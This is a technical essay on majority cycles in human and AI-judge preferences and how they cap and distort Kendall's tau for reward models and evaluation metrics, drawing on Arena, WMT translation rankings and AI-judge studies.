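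*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) used Arena data to examine chains of three models in which the first beat the second and the second beat the third. A fitted Bradley-Terry ranking kept the order of 77% of these chains, compared with 68% for Elo, a rating system from chess that updates after every match. The 23% that Bradley-Terry broke are not all cycles, because a ranking can also break a chain by contradicting a narrow majority where no cycle exists, as happened with St. Gallen and Barcelona in the Vienna survey.

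The evidence on AI systems therefore points to a small effect. Win rates in Arena votes typically differ by only about 2 percentage points from what a single set of scores would predict, though that is more than chance would explain. In the cycle among Arena's image generators, the majorities were only 51% and 52%. Such cycles make the order of closely matched systems uncertain but don't call large differences into question. Adam Lopez also found cycles in human judgments of machine translation systems, years before chatbot leaderboards existed.

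### Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges

More researchers have counted cycles in the preferences of AI judges than in those of people, perhaps because a judge can compare every pair cheaply. These counts don't measure human preferences, even when they appear in a paper about human data. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but tested transitivity on AI judges.

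Many of the human preferences in that collection could not have formed a cycle. They come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later but has a higher score. Each comment has a single score, so the preferences among the comments on one question are always consistent with the order of their scores.

An AI judge's cycle rate depends on how researchers obtain its verdicts. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of 2.0% for GPT-4o when it compared responses on a five-point scale without written reasoning and the researchers averaged over the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. Judges that reasoned in writing before ranking pairs were more accurate but also more cyclic, so a low cycle rate doesn't guarantee accurate judgments. *Can LLMs Rank?* notes that earlier studies list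 consistency and ranking accuracy in separate tables, which makes it hard to see how the two are related.

Random variation doesn't explain all of these cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) compares language models' choices with what independent noise around a single ranking would produce, a baseline like Xing's but for AI preferences. The choices were significantly less transitive than this baseline for every combination of model and data set, even when the prompt and the order of presentation stayed the same. A benchmark's reference data can therefore contain these cycles if it uses an AI judge's verdicts in place of human votes, whether or not people's preferences are cyclic.

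### Responses to a single prompt

Reward models score responses to one prompt at a time, and there is very little human evidence on whether preferences among such responses form cycles. An Arena battle provides one vote on one pair of responses to one visitor's prompt, so it can't reveal a cycle among responses. Pooled results for whole systems don't settle the question either, because they can show a cycle when no single prompt has one, as in the example with code, stories and facts. They can also hide cycles that exist on every prompt. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on half of the prompts, and have the opposite preferences with equal margins on the other half, the pooled votes split evenly on every pair.

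The most direct measurement is from *TASTE* (2026), in which designers ranked AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria, such as typography and visual hierarchy. *TASTE* pooled the rankings and counted how many of 80 cases contained a majority cycle on each criterion. Random rankings would produce a cycle in 21.1% of cases, or about 17 of the 80. The observed rate was at or below that level on all nine criteria, and significantly below it on four. The p-values for those four correspond to between 5 and 9 cycles.

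*TASTE* interprets this as a sign that the designers shared a weak common order, with individual noise, because groups with conflicting tastes would have produced more cycles than chance. That holds for groups that differ as the three annotators in the Condorcet example do, but two camps with exactly opposite rankings produce no cycles, since the larger camp's order wins every comparison. The low rates are therefore good evidence against a Condorcet pattern but weaker evidence against disagreement in general. The cycles were not negligible either, since even 5 cases in 80 is 6%, and in each of those cases no ranking could match all of the majorities.

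Researchers could also count cycles in votes on text. In *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), several people independently ranked the replies to each prompt, and the project used a voting rule to merge their rankings into one. A single ranking cannot contain a cycle, so a count would have to start from the individual rankings. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a data set in which at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. Its responses were deliberately varied to bring out differences in taste, so cycles might be more common than among ordinary responses.

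Any such count should be compared with a baseline that matches how people voted. If three annotators with no preferences each rank three responses at random, their majorities form a cycle 5.6% of the time. If they instead vote at random on each pair separately, the figure is 25%. An observed rate of 10% would be above the first baseline but well below the second. With 2,582 prompts and a rate of around 10%, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, which should be enough precision to detect an excess of even two points over the baseline, provided the annotations cover every pair of responses.

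## What tau measures when the human preferences contain a cycle

Researchers can still compute tau when votes on AI outputs contain a majority cycle, but no reward model can then reach a tau of 1. The highest possible tau depends on the smallest number of majorities that a ranking can contradict.

### The tau ceiling

Suppose n items form N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with a majority winner, and a model ranks the items without ties. If the ranking contradicts D of the majorities, it agrees with the other N − D, so

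tau = ((N − D) − D)/N = 1 − 2D/N.

The smallest possible D is the Slater index, the number of majorities that the best possible ranking gets wrong. The highest tau that any ranking can reach is therefore

tau ceiling = 1 − 2 × (Slater index)/N.

Reversing a ranking turns every agreement into a disagreement and flips the sign of its tau. The ceiling therefore cannot be negative, and the lowest possible tau is the negative of the ceiling. Pairwise accuracy has a corresponding limit, given by the formula tau = 2 × accuracy − 1, which *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) derives.

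| Majority tournament | Pairs | Slater index | Tau ceiling | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three items in a cycle | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Four items with any cycle | 6 | 1 | 0.67 | 83% |
| Five items, each beating the next two | 10 | 3 | 0.40 | 70% |
| Nine items in order, but the last beats the first | 36 | 1 | 0.94 | 97% |

The nine items have seven circular triads, but the ceiling is still 0.94 because reversing one preference removes them all. A single cycle lowers the ceiling most when the set is small. With three responses to a prompt, it lowers the ceiling from 1 to 0.33. With the eight image generators on Arena, three of which formed a cycle, it lowers the ceiling only to 0.93, assuming there were no other cycles.

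Benchmarks often compute tau for each prompt and average the results. If 10% of prompts have a cycle among three responses and the rest have none, the highest possible average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.93.

### The six rankings of a three-item cycle

Suppose most annotators prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model can rank the three responses in six ways.

| Model's ranking | Agrees on A over B? | Agrees on B over C? | Agrees on C over A? | Tau |
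|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Yes | Yes | No | +1/3 |
| B, C, A | No | Yes | Yes | +1/3 |
| C, A, B | Yes | No | Yes | +1/3 |
| A, C, B | Yes | No | No | −1/3 |
| B, A, C | No | Yes | No | −1/3 |
| C, B, A | No | No | Yes | −1/3 |

The three rankings with the highest tau each put a different response first. A developer choosing the best of three drafts could therefore get a different choice from each of three reward models with the same tau. Each response also comes first in one of the rankings that score −1/3, so tau contains no information about which response should win. It shows only whether the model's ranking follows the direction of the cycle or reverses it.

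No other fair rule could pick a single winner from these majorities, because each response has the same position in the loop. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016) states that in a circular tournament with any odd number of items, every rule that doesn't depend on the items' names makes all the items joint winners.

Tau is more informative if a fourth response, D, beats the other three. The maximum tau rises to 2/3, and the three rankings that reach it all put D first. They differ only in the order of A, B and C.

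In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built four data sets of three-way cycles from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated AI responses, and trained Bradley-Terry reward models on them. The models' accuracy was 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. Three of these results are close to the ceiling of 66.7% for any reward model on such cycles, though Zhang and colleagues compare all four to random guessing. They also designed a model that can represent cycles, and it scored 100% on all four data sets.

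Training doesn't necessarily lead a reward model to one of the three better rankings. If each majority is two thirds, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are equal for all three responses, because each response wins one comparison and loses the other by the same margin. Small chance differences in the scores then decide the ranking, and they are as likely to produce a tau of −1/3 as +1/3.

### Counting votes instead of majorities

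Tau against majorities ignores the size of each majority. Researchers can instead count individual votes:

vote-level tau = (votes the model agrees with − votes it disagrees with)/all votes.

Joty, Guzmán and colleagues tested translation metrics this way in *Discourse Structure in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2017). Human judges ranked five translations of a sentence at a time. Each ranking gave ten pairwise verdicts, and every verdict counted, even when several judges had compared the same pair. If two judges disagree about a pair, one verdict counts for the metric and the other against it, whatever scores the metric gives. Vote-level tau can therefore be below 1 for every possible metric, even when the preferences contain no cycle.

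Suppose each majority in the three-item cycle has two thirds of the vote. A free pairwise predictor, meaning a model that takes two responses and predicts a winner without having to be consistent across pairs, can match every majority. It then agrees with 2/3 of the votes, so its vote-level tau is 1/3. A reward model can match only two of the three majorities, so it agrees with at most (2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 5/9 of the votes, and its vote-level tau is at most 1/9. However, the number of comparisons a pairwise predictor needs grows with the square of the number of responses, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out for models that read two responses together.

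When the majorities differ in size, rankings that agree with the same number of majorities can agree with different numbers of individual votes. In the earlier example, ten people vote on each pair, and the results are 9–1 for A over B, 8–2 for B over C and 6–4 for C over A.

| Model's ranking | Tau against majorities | Votes it agrees with, out of 30 | Vote-level tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +1/3 | 21 | 0.40 |
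| C, A, B | +1/3 | 17 | 0.13 |
| B, C, A | +1/3 | 15 | 0 |
| A, C, B | −1/3 | 15 | 0 |
| B, A, C | −1/3 | 13 | −0.13 |
| C, B, A | −1/3 | 9 | −0.40 |

The ranking A > B > C scores highest against the votes. B > C > A and A > C > B tie against the votes, although their tau scores against the majority preferences differ by 2/3.

### Noise, cycles and model error

A low vote-level tau can reflect a bad model, annotators who disagree, or a cycle. An identity from Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, makes it possible to separate the three. For any ranking,

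votes contradicted = minority votes on every pair + margins of the majorities it contradicts.

A ranking that sides with a 6–4 majority contradicts the 4 minority votes. If it sides with the minority, it contradicts 6 votes, which is the same 4 plus the margin of 2. The shortfall from perfect agreement therefore has three parts:

- Annotator noise is the minority votes, which even a free pairwise predictor gets wrong.
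- The cycle cost is the smallest total margin that any ranking has to contradict.
- Model error is whatever further margin this model's ranking contradicts.

The table applies the split to two models.

| Share of votes contradicted | Majorities of two thirds, model ranks A, C, B | Votes of 9–1, 8–2 and 6–4, model ranks C, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator noise | 3/9 | 7/30 |
| Cycle cost | 1/9 | 2/30 |
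| Model error | 1/9 | 4/30 |
| Total | 5/9 | 13/30 |

Each share is doubled in tau because a contradicted vote removes an agreement and adds a disagreement. In the left-hand column, the model's vote-level tau is −1/9, which is 10/9 below perfect agreement. This gap consists of 6/9 from noise, 2/9 from the cycle and 2/9 from the model's own error.

"Noise" is a loose name for minority votes. In the Condorcet example, a third of the votes are minority votes, even though every annotator reports a consistent ranking without mistakes. Researchers would need to ask annotators the same questions more than once to tell mistakes from real differences in taste. The cycle cost is a minimum for the whole data set, so it doesn't show which pairs a particular model gets wrong. The model that ranks C, A, B contradicts only the majority for B over C, but the split still attributes 2 of those 6 votes to the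 cycle.

If every annotator has a consistent ranking, the cycle cost for three responses is at most 1/9. By the triangle inequality for mixtures of rankings, the three majorities' shares total at most 2, so the smallest is at most two thirds. Its margin is at most a third of the votes on one pair, or a ninth of all the votes. The Condorcet example is therefore the worst case for three responses. The same reasoning rules out a circular triad when every majority exceeds two thirds, a classical result that Madarasi also uses. This reasoning doesn't apply when different people vote on different pairs.

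Noise can reduce accuracy much more than cycles do. In *TASTE*, where five designers judged each pair of AI-generated designs, the majority held 74.1% of the votes on average, so noise accounts for the other 25.9%. *TASTE* describes the 74.1% as one rater's accuracy against the other four, but the formula it gives is the majority's share of all five votes, which is the highest accuracy a free pairwise predictor can achieve. If each designer's votes follow a consistent ranking, a cycle among three designs always makes the best single ranking match one fewer of the 15 votes than a free pairwise predictor, because at least two of the cycle's majorities have to be 3–2. If one in ten sets of three designs had a cycle, the average loss would be 0.7% of the votes.

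Calculating how much a cycle lowers the highest achievable tau requires finding the ranking that agrees most with the human preferences. Madarasi proves that this is NP-hard even with three annotators who split 2–1 on every pair. With four responses, however, there are only 24 rankings to check.

### The same split in the training loss

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides training loss in a similar way, into three parts. The first is loss that no model can avoid. The second arises because the model represents different responses as the same, and the third because no set of scores fits the preferences that remain.

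The main example is a three-response cycle with majorities of two thirds. Even a perfect forecast of the vote shares has a loss of 0.918 bits per comparison. The best reward model gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts 50% for each pair and has a loss of 1 bit. The cycle accounts for the 0.082-bit difference.

Suppose the model's representation cannot distinguish A from C, so it treats them as one response. On average, that response splits the votes evenly with B, because A beats B by as much as C loses to it. The model no longer detects a cycle, but its loss is still 1 bit. The same 0.082 bits of that loss now count as a failure of representation.

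Dong and colleagues call this a trade-off, and in their experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot conversations, the total loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. Adding detail to a representation can expose a cycle, but it cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because the model could still give the newly separated responses equal scores. Any rise in loss probably comes from how Dong and colleagues fitted the rewards.

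### Average agreement with each annotator

If every annotator judges every pair, vote-level tau, which pools all the votes, equals the average of the model's tau with each annotator. This is because each annotator's tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the same number of pairs.

In the Condorcet example, a model that ranks the responses A, B, C has a tau of 1 with the annotator who has the same ranking and −1/3 with each of the other two. The average is (1 − 1/3 − 1/3)/3 = 1/9, or about 0.11. No ranking has a higher average, even though a tau of 0.11 would usually suggest a poor model.

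The average tau and the vote-level tau can differ when annotators judge different numbers of pairs. If one annotator judges three pairs and another judges one, and the model agrees with the first on all three but disagrees with the second, the average tau is 0 and the vote-level tau is (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5.

Neuroscientists use the same kind of average when they compare models with brain activity. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* measures a model by its average correlation with each person's data. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* adds a "noise ceiling", an estimate of how well the true model would do. The best fit to everyone's data gives an upper bound because it also fits the noise. For a lower bound, researchers leave out one person at a time, find the best fit to the others and test it on the person left out.

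The two bounds can be far apart when the votes form a cycle, as in the Condorcet example. If we leave out the annotator who ranks C, A, B, the other two agree only that B is better than C. Three rankings fit them equally well: A, B, C; B, A, C; and B, C, A. Their taus with the missing annotator are −1/3, −1 and −1/3, an average of −0.56. The same happens whichever annotator we leave out, so the bounds are −0.56 and 0.11. In a larger group split equally among the three rankings, if we leave out one person who ranks C, A, B, the best fits to everyone else are A, B, C and B, C, A, and each has a tau of −1/3 with the missing person. The lower bound is therefore −0.33 however large such a group is, while the upper bound is still 0.11. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) raises a separate problem, the bias in ceilings for emotion labels when they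 are estimated from a few annotations per item.

### Why the usual significance test fails

The usual significance test compares a model's tau with the taus of random rankings. If the human preferences form a total order of n items, the random taus have mean 0 and variance 2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1)), which is about 0.41 for three items. If the preferences form a three-item cycle, the mean is still 0, but tau can only be +1/3 or −1/3, so the variance is 1/9, or about 0.11.

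For any majority tournament, the variance over random rankings is

variance of tau = (N + sum over all items of (wins − losses)²)/(3N²).

The wins and losses matter because the way a random ranking orders one pair is not independent of how it orders another. Two thirds of the time, it places A either above both B and C or below both. If A won both votes, the ranking therefore tends to match both or neither, which widens the spread of tau. If A won one vote and lost the other, the ranking tends to match only one of them, and their contributions to tau cancel. This happens for every item in a cycle, because each has both a win and a loss.

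The error can change the conclusion of a test. The variance of tau is 0.033 for the circle of five and 0.167 for five items in order. Suppose a model reaches 0.4, the highest tau any ranking can reach against the circle. The usual test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.24, because 29 of the 120 possible rankings score at least 0.4 against a total order. Only 5 of the 120 reach 0.4 against the circle, so the correct p-value is 0.04.

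Researchers can avoid the problem by shuffling the model's scores among the items many times, keeping the human majorities fixed, and recomputing tau each time. Joty and colleagues also used a randomisation test to compare metrics, because their tau, computed from pairwise judgments, didn't meet the assumptions of standard tests. The usual formula's error is small when cycles are rare. If 10% of prompts with three responses have a cycle, the standard deviation of the average tau is less than 4% below the value the formula gives.

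### Cycles that a benchmark cannot reveal

A cycle needs at least three responses, so a benchmark with one pair of responses per prompt cannot reveal one. Such cycles can still lower a model's score.

Suppose every prompt has three possible responses whose majority preferences form a cycle, and the benchmark's designers pick one of the three pairs at random for each prompt. Their data contain no cycles, so they calculate a ceiling of 1. A reward model whose scores don't depend on which pair they picked will agree with the majority at most 2/3 of the time on average, so its expected tau is at most 1/3. The limit would be the same if the benchmark included all three pairs, but with only one, the whole shortfall looks like model error. If the benchmark also has only one vote per pair, it can't show disagreement between annotators, so annotator noise looks like model error too.

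Missing pairs can hide cycles in larger sets too. In the circle of five, the best ranking contradicts three majorities. If nobody voted on those three pairs, the remaining seven would fit the ranking perfectly, and the ceiling would appear to be 1 instead of 0.4.

Leaderboards often have many such gaps. The Arena votes that Xing tested covered 74 of the 496 pairs among 32 models. If those pairs were chosen at random, we would expect only about 16 of the 4,960 sets of three models to have votes on all three pairs. The 2012 French–English data that Joty and colleagues used had 15 translation systems, but each ranking included only five of them and so covered 10 of the 105 pairs. Finding few cycles in data like these is weak evidence that the preferences are transitive.

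### Does a shared ceiling matter?

Every reward model faces the same ceiling on a given data set, so the ceiling does not affect how models rank there. If one model has a tau of 0.50 and another has 0.45 on the same pairs, the first is ahead whether the ceiling is 1 or 0.6.

Metrics can be compared fairly only if tau is computed on the same pairs for each. Deutsch and colleagues found that some translation metrics gave every translation of a difficult sentence the same score, which left tau undefined and removed those sentences from the average. The metrics' averages then covered different sets of sentences and were not fairly comparable. If a sentence with cyclic preferences were removed for only some metrics, the highest achievable average would also differ between metrics.

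Comparisons across data sets are less reliable because the ceilings can differ. Suppose a reward model has a tau of 0.55 on creative writing, where the ceiling is 0.60, and 0.70 on factual questions, where the ceiling is 1. The model is nearly as good as a ranking can be on writing, despite the lower tau, and has much more room to improve on factual questions.

The number of votes per pair can also change the ceiling. In the earlier example with true majorities of 60%, 60% and 69%, the preferences follow an order, but random error in the votes can still produce a cycle. The average ceiling is 0.85 with one vote per pair and 0.97 with 25. The same model could therefore have a higher tau with 25 votes per pair, even though the responses and people's preferences are the same.

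*UrbanAlign* (2026) compares an AI system's judgments of city images with human votes and shows how much the choice of baseline can matter, though the limits it measures come from human disagreement in general, not specifically from cycles. The system was slightly more accurate on which place looks more boring (70.6%) than on which looks livelier (69.4%). But two random halves of the human voters agreed 85.5% of the time on boring places and 78.4% on lively ones, so the system was 14.9 points below human agreement on the first question and 9.0 points below it on the second. The system slightly exceeded human agreement on which place looks safer, so that agreement isn't a strict ceiling.

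An absolute value of tau is also unreliable unless the highest achievable value is known. If a reward model's tau stays at 0.60 through several rounds of training, its developer needs to know whether the maximum is 0.65 or 1 before deciding whether more training could help.

Tau also depends on which items are compared. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) compares human and AI evaluations of 75 search systems. Removing the 15 weakest systems, which were easy to tell apart from the rest, lowered tau from 0.89 to 0.84. Easy items can obscure a cycle in the same way. For three systems in a cycle, tau has a ceiling of 0.33. Adding seven systems that all voters rank below them in the same order raises the ceiling to 0.96, but the order of the top three remains as uncertain as before.

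## Building a human reference ranking from cyclic data

For most benchmarks, researchers combine the votes into a single human ranking, called the reference ranking, and compute tau between it and the model's ranking instead of against the majorities. A model can match any ranking perfectly, so a tau of 1 becomes possible again and tau no longer shows the ceiling. But there are several ways to turn a cycle into a ranking, and a model's tau depends on which one the researchers use.

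### Three ways to break a cycle

Suppose 100 people vote on each pair of four responses:

- A beats B 82–18 and D 69–31;
- B beats C 62–38 and D 55–45;
- D beats C 65–35;
- C beats A 92–8.

The example comes from *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026), with the log odds divided by ten to make the margins less extreme. C's win over A creates two circular triads, one with B and one with D.

The simplest method ranks responses by win rate, the share of votes each response won across all its comparisons. C has 55%, A 53%, D 47% and B 45%. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same order. It fits scores so that each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and when every pair has the same number of votes, a response with more wins always gets a higher score.

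A feedback arc set gives a ranking by reversing some of the majorities. If we reverse as few as possible, we reverse only C's win over A, and the ranking is A, B, D, C. If we instead minimize the total margin reversed, we keep that win, which has a margin of 84 votes, and reverse B's and D's wins over C, whose margins total 24 + 30 = 54 votes. The ranking is then C, A, B, D.

Suppose a reward model ranks the responses A, B, D, C. This ranking agrees with five of the six majorities, as many as any ranking can.

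| How researchers build the reference | Reference ranking | Majorities it matches | The model's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate or Bradley-Terry | C, A, D, B | 3 of 6 | −0.33 |
| Fewest majorities reversed | A, B, D, C | 5 of 6 | 1 |
| Smallest total margin reversed | C, A, B, D | 4 of 6 | 0 |

The model's tau ranges from −0.33 to 1 depending on the reference ranking, even though the votes and the model stay the same. Of the two feedback-arc rankings, only the one based on margins places C above A, which C beat by a large margin. Win rates don't reflect who beat whom. Ranking by them places D above B, even though B beat D, because D did better against A and C.

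### Xing's reversed ranking

Bradley-Terry can produce a misleading reference even when the majorities contain no cycle. In Xing's three-item example, which he derives from uneven attention, every majority favours the better item. The log odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is small and positive. With equal votes on each pair, the fitted scores are about 8ε/3 for A, 10ε/3 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first.

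If ε is 0.4, A beats B and C with 60% of the vote each, and B beats C with 88%. The exact fit gives B a score of about 1.1, A 1.0 and C 0.

| Pair | Actual vote | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

B's large win over C outweighs its loss to A.

A reward model that ranks the items A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair, but its tau against the fitted ranking B, A, C is only 1/3. A model that ranks them B, A, C gets a tau of 1, even though most voters prefer A to B. With 100 votes on each pair, the first model agrees with 208 of the 300 votes and the second with 188.

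The fitted order also depends on how often people compare each pair. If the A–B pair had twice as many votes as each of the others, with the same percentages, the Bradley-Terry fit would put A first. On a leaderboard like Arena, the platform's choice of which models to match can therefore change the reference ranking without changing anyone's preferences.

A feedback arc set avoids this reversal because the ranking keeps every majority when there is no cycle. But it treats even a narrow majority as a fact about the order, when a few different votes could have changed it.

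### Translation rankings in 2010 and 2011

Researchers in machine translation ran into these problems well before reward models existed. The annual Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) has people judge competing translation systems. In 2010 and 2011, the organisers collected rankings of up to five translations, with ties allowed, and split them into pairs, as in the data that Joty and colleagues used. A system's score was the share of its comparisons that it won or tied. The organisers used the resulting order as the official result and graded automatic metrics by their Spearman's rho with it.

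Ondřej Bojar and others objected in 2011 that this score rewarded ties, and proposed leaving them out. Hopkins and May (2013) illustrate the problem in *Models of Translation Competitions* with two equally good systems, A and B, that each win a third of their contests against each other and tie the rest. Both score 67%. If someone enters an identical copy of B, it always ties with B, so B's score rises to 83% while A's stays the same.

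Lopez (2012) pointed out in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order* that every such score also depends on which opponents a system faced. In his example, B loses to A three times and beats C and D once each, for a score of 2/5. C loses once to A and once to B but beats D twice, for a score of 2/4. C therefore ranks above B, although B won their only contest and the results contain no cycle.

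Lopez proposed ranking systems with a minimum feedback arc set, which minimizes a penalty equal to the total margin of the majorities the ranking contradicts. This problem is NP-hard, but the penalty from arranging the lower places doesn't depend on the order of the systems above them, so it is enough to find the best order for each possible set of top systems. For 25 systems, there are about 34 million such sets, compared with more than 10²⁵ possible orders. Lopez's program built rankings from the top down, always extending the one with the lowest penalty so far, which is quick when there are few cycles. It solved all 25 of the WMT tasks he studied in a few minutes.

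Only 9 of the 25 tasks were acyclic. Eight of these were contests between system combinations, which merge the output of several translation programs, and had only two to eight entrants each. Two of the eight had two entrants, so a cycle was impossible. Of the other 17 tasks, which had 8 to 25 systems each, only one was acyclic.

Lopez then added up the margins of all the majorities that each method's rankings contradicted.

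| Ranking method | Judgments violated, 25 tasks |
|---|---|
| Minimum feedback arc set | 396 |
| Wins, leaving out ties | 979 |
| Wins and ties (official score) | 1,140 |
| Wins only, with ties in the total | 1,215 |

The cycles account for only the 396 violations that no ranking could avoid. The other methods added between 583 and 819 more, so the choice of method caused more violations than the cycles did. Both numbers are small compared with the roughly 187,000 judgments in the 25 tasks, which include ties and comparisons with human translations. The unavoidable violations are about 0.2% of that total.

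A small number of violations can still change the order. In the one large acyclic task, English to Czech in 2011, a system called CU-Marecek beat each of the other nine systems, but the official ranking put it third. A metric that matched every human majority would have had a rho of 0.94 with that ranking, or a tau of 0.82, and errors in the reference would have looked like errors in the metric.

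The largest disagreement was in a task with eight Urdu–English systems. The ranking by share of outright wins, with ties counted in the total number of comparisons, had a rho of only 0.43 (equivalent to a tau of 0.29) with the feedback-arc ranking and 0.19 with the official ranking. The official and feedback-arc rankings agreed much better, with a rho of 0.93, so the 0.43 reflects one badly chosen method rather than a general lack of order. Still, a metric that exactly reproduced one of these human rankings could have looked almost useless when evaluated against another.

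Lopez considered the French–English task of 2010 the hardest to rank. The best ranking of its 24 systems violated 61 judgments, and he concluded that there was "simply no sensible way" to arrange them. This seems too strong, because the 61 judgments are spread over 24 of the 276 pairs, with margins of one to six votes. If no pairs were tied, the best ranking has a tau of at least 0.83 with the majority preferences. There were only about 28 judgments per pair, including ties. Two equally good systems would differ by six or more out of 28 votes about a third of the time, so sampling error could explain many of these cycles.

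Lopez didn't think the feedback arc set fully solved the problem either. He advised researchers to reconsider whether to use total orders, especially for grading metrics, because the choice among orders can be arbitrary and adds noise to the reference.

### Systems too close to order

WMT's organisers responded to the criticism with more ranking methods. Their 2012 report gave five different rankings for English to German, with no guidance on which to trust. Hopkins and May argued that the problem was asking for a ranking, since a ranking doesn't show how far apart the systems are.

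They imagine a competition with one terrific system and three that are almost equally good. The true order is Terrific, Close 1, Close 2, Close 3.

| Proposed ranking | Rho | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Terrific, Close 3, Close 1, Close 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Close 1, Terrific, Close 2, Close 3 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Rho and tau are both higher for the ranking that puts Close 1 above Terrific. Most people would prefer the other ranking, whose only mistakes are among systems that hardly differ. Counting the votes that each ranking agrees with gives the more sensible answer. If Terrific wins 90% of the vote against each rival and the other majorities are 51%, the ranking with Terrific first agrees with 70% of the votes and the other agrees with 57%.

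Hopkins and May wanted to replace the argument over rankings with a test, so they had each method predict the outcome of new comparisons (a win for either system, or a tie) and scored the predictions by perplexity, a form of log loss. One method estimated every pair separately, so it could represent any cycle. Others combined the two systems' overall records of wins, losses and ties. A third kind gave each system a single ability, much as Bradley-Terry does, with random variation in translation quality and in the judges' perceptions.

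The models with one ability per system predicted best for the 2010 and 2011 competitions. In 2012, they did as well as two of the methods that used overall records. The method that estimated each pair separately was never among the best. This is evidence against large, predictable cycles, but it doesn't show that the preferences were transitive. Hopkins and May trained each model on at most 3,200 comparisons, or about 17 per pair for 20 systems. With so little data, a method that estimates 190 pairs separately will predict poorly even if some of the cycles are real.

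They also re-examined the English–Czech task. According to their model, CU-Marecek and the two systems officially ranked above it were so close that any order of the three was "essentially arbitrary". Their analysis suggested four levels of quality instead of a full ranking.

This reply weakens Lopez's complaint about the official order but supports his advice on metrics. If the top three systems have no meaningful order, the official ranking was not very unfair to CU-Marecek, but any metric that ordered the three differently still got a lower rho. Good prediction also doesn't guarantee a good reference ranking. In Xing's example, the best possible set of single scores still puts B above A.

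### From rankings to scores at WMT

In 2016, WMT collected five-way rankings and converted them into scores with TrueSkill, but it also tested direct assessment, in which people score one translation at a time. WMT (2016) reported correlations of 0.920 to 0.997 between the two sets of results for seven language pairs. Direct assessment replaced ranking as the official method in 2017, and WMT graded metrics by their Pearson correlation with the human scores, which reflects the gaps between systems as well as their order.

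More recent methods ask annotators to mark errors before giving a score. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) compared one such method with an expert evaluation, and the two ordered 94.9% of 78 system pairs the same way. A repeat of the expert evaluation also agreed with the original on 94.9% of pairs, so even a second human evaluation had a tau of only 0.90 with the first. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) used error span annotation for most language pairs and reported clusters of winning systems.

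WMT (2026) planned to show annotators competing translations together again in 2026. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which annotators see several translations side by side but still give each a score from 0% to 100%. A system's result is its average score, which avoids fitting a model to incomplete comparisons. WMT grades the 2026 metrics by their correlation with these scores.

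Average scores can't form a cycle, even if pairwise preferences would have. The scores also depend slightly on which other translations are on the screen. Seeing a stronger translation alongside lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average, close to the 0.6-point gap between the top two systems when annotators saw three at a time. Zouhar and colleagues show translations in random combinations so that this effect largely averages out.

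How translations are presented to annotators can still change the reference ranking. For ten English–Japanese systems, one of them a professional human translator, showing annotators one translation at a time and showing them three gave rankings with a tau of 0.82. The human translator was fifth in the first ranking and third in the second. Sampling error may explain some of the difference, but a metric could match one of these human rankings perfectly and still order 4 of the 45 system pairs differently from the other.

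### One baseline or a round robin

The same choices arise when an AI judge produces the ranking under test. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, has a judge compare every model with one fixed baseline, GPT-4-Turbo, and ranks the models by win rate. This is inexpensive, but it ignores how the models do against each other. In Xing's example, with C as the baseline, B wins 88% of the time and A wins 60%, so B ranks first even though A beats B directly.

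Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how much the choice of baseline changes a ranking. They had GPT-4-Turbo judge every pair among 20 models, then ranked the models using each one in turn as the baseline. On average, 61% of the models held the same position in any two rankings, but only 20% held the same position in all 20.

There were no majority cycles between models once the researchers averaged over all the prompts and both presentation orders, so such cycles didn't cause this. Cycles did occur on individual prompts, in 4% to 8% of cases for the four sets of three models that the researchers examined most closely, and they were most frequent among models of similar quality. The averaged win rates still didn't fit a single set of scores. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their contests with each other, so a single set of scores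 would give them the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%.

Xu and colleagues replaced the fixed baseline with a round robin, in which every model is paired with every other, and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. They then compared the rankings from both methods with the human ranking from Arena.

| Ranking of 20 models | Kendall correlation with Arena | Pairs reversed, out of 190 |
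|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round robin | 68.4% | 30 |
| Fixed baseline, adjusted for length | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round robin, adjusted for length | 86.3% | 13 |

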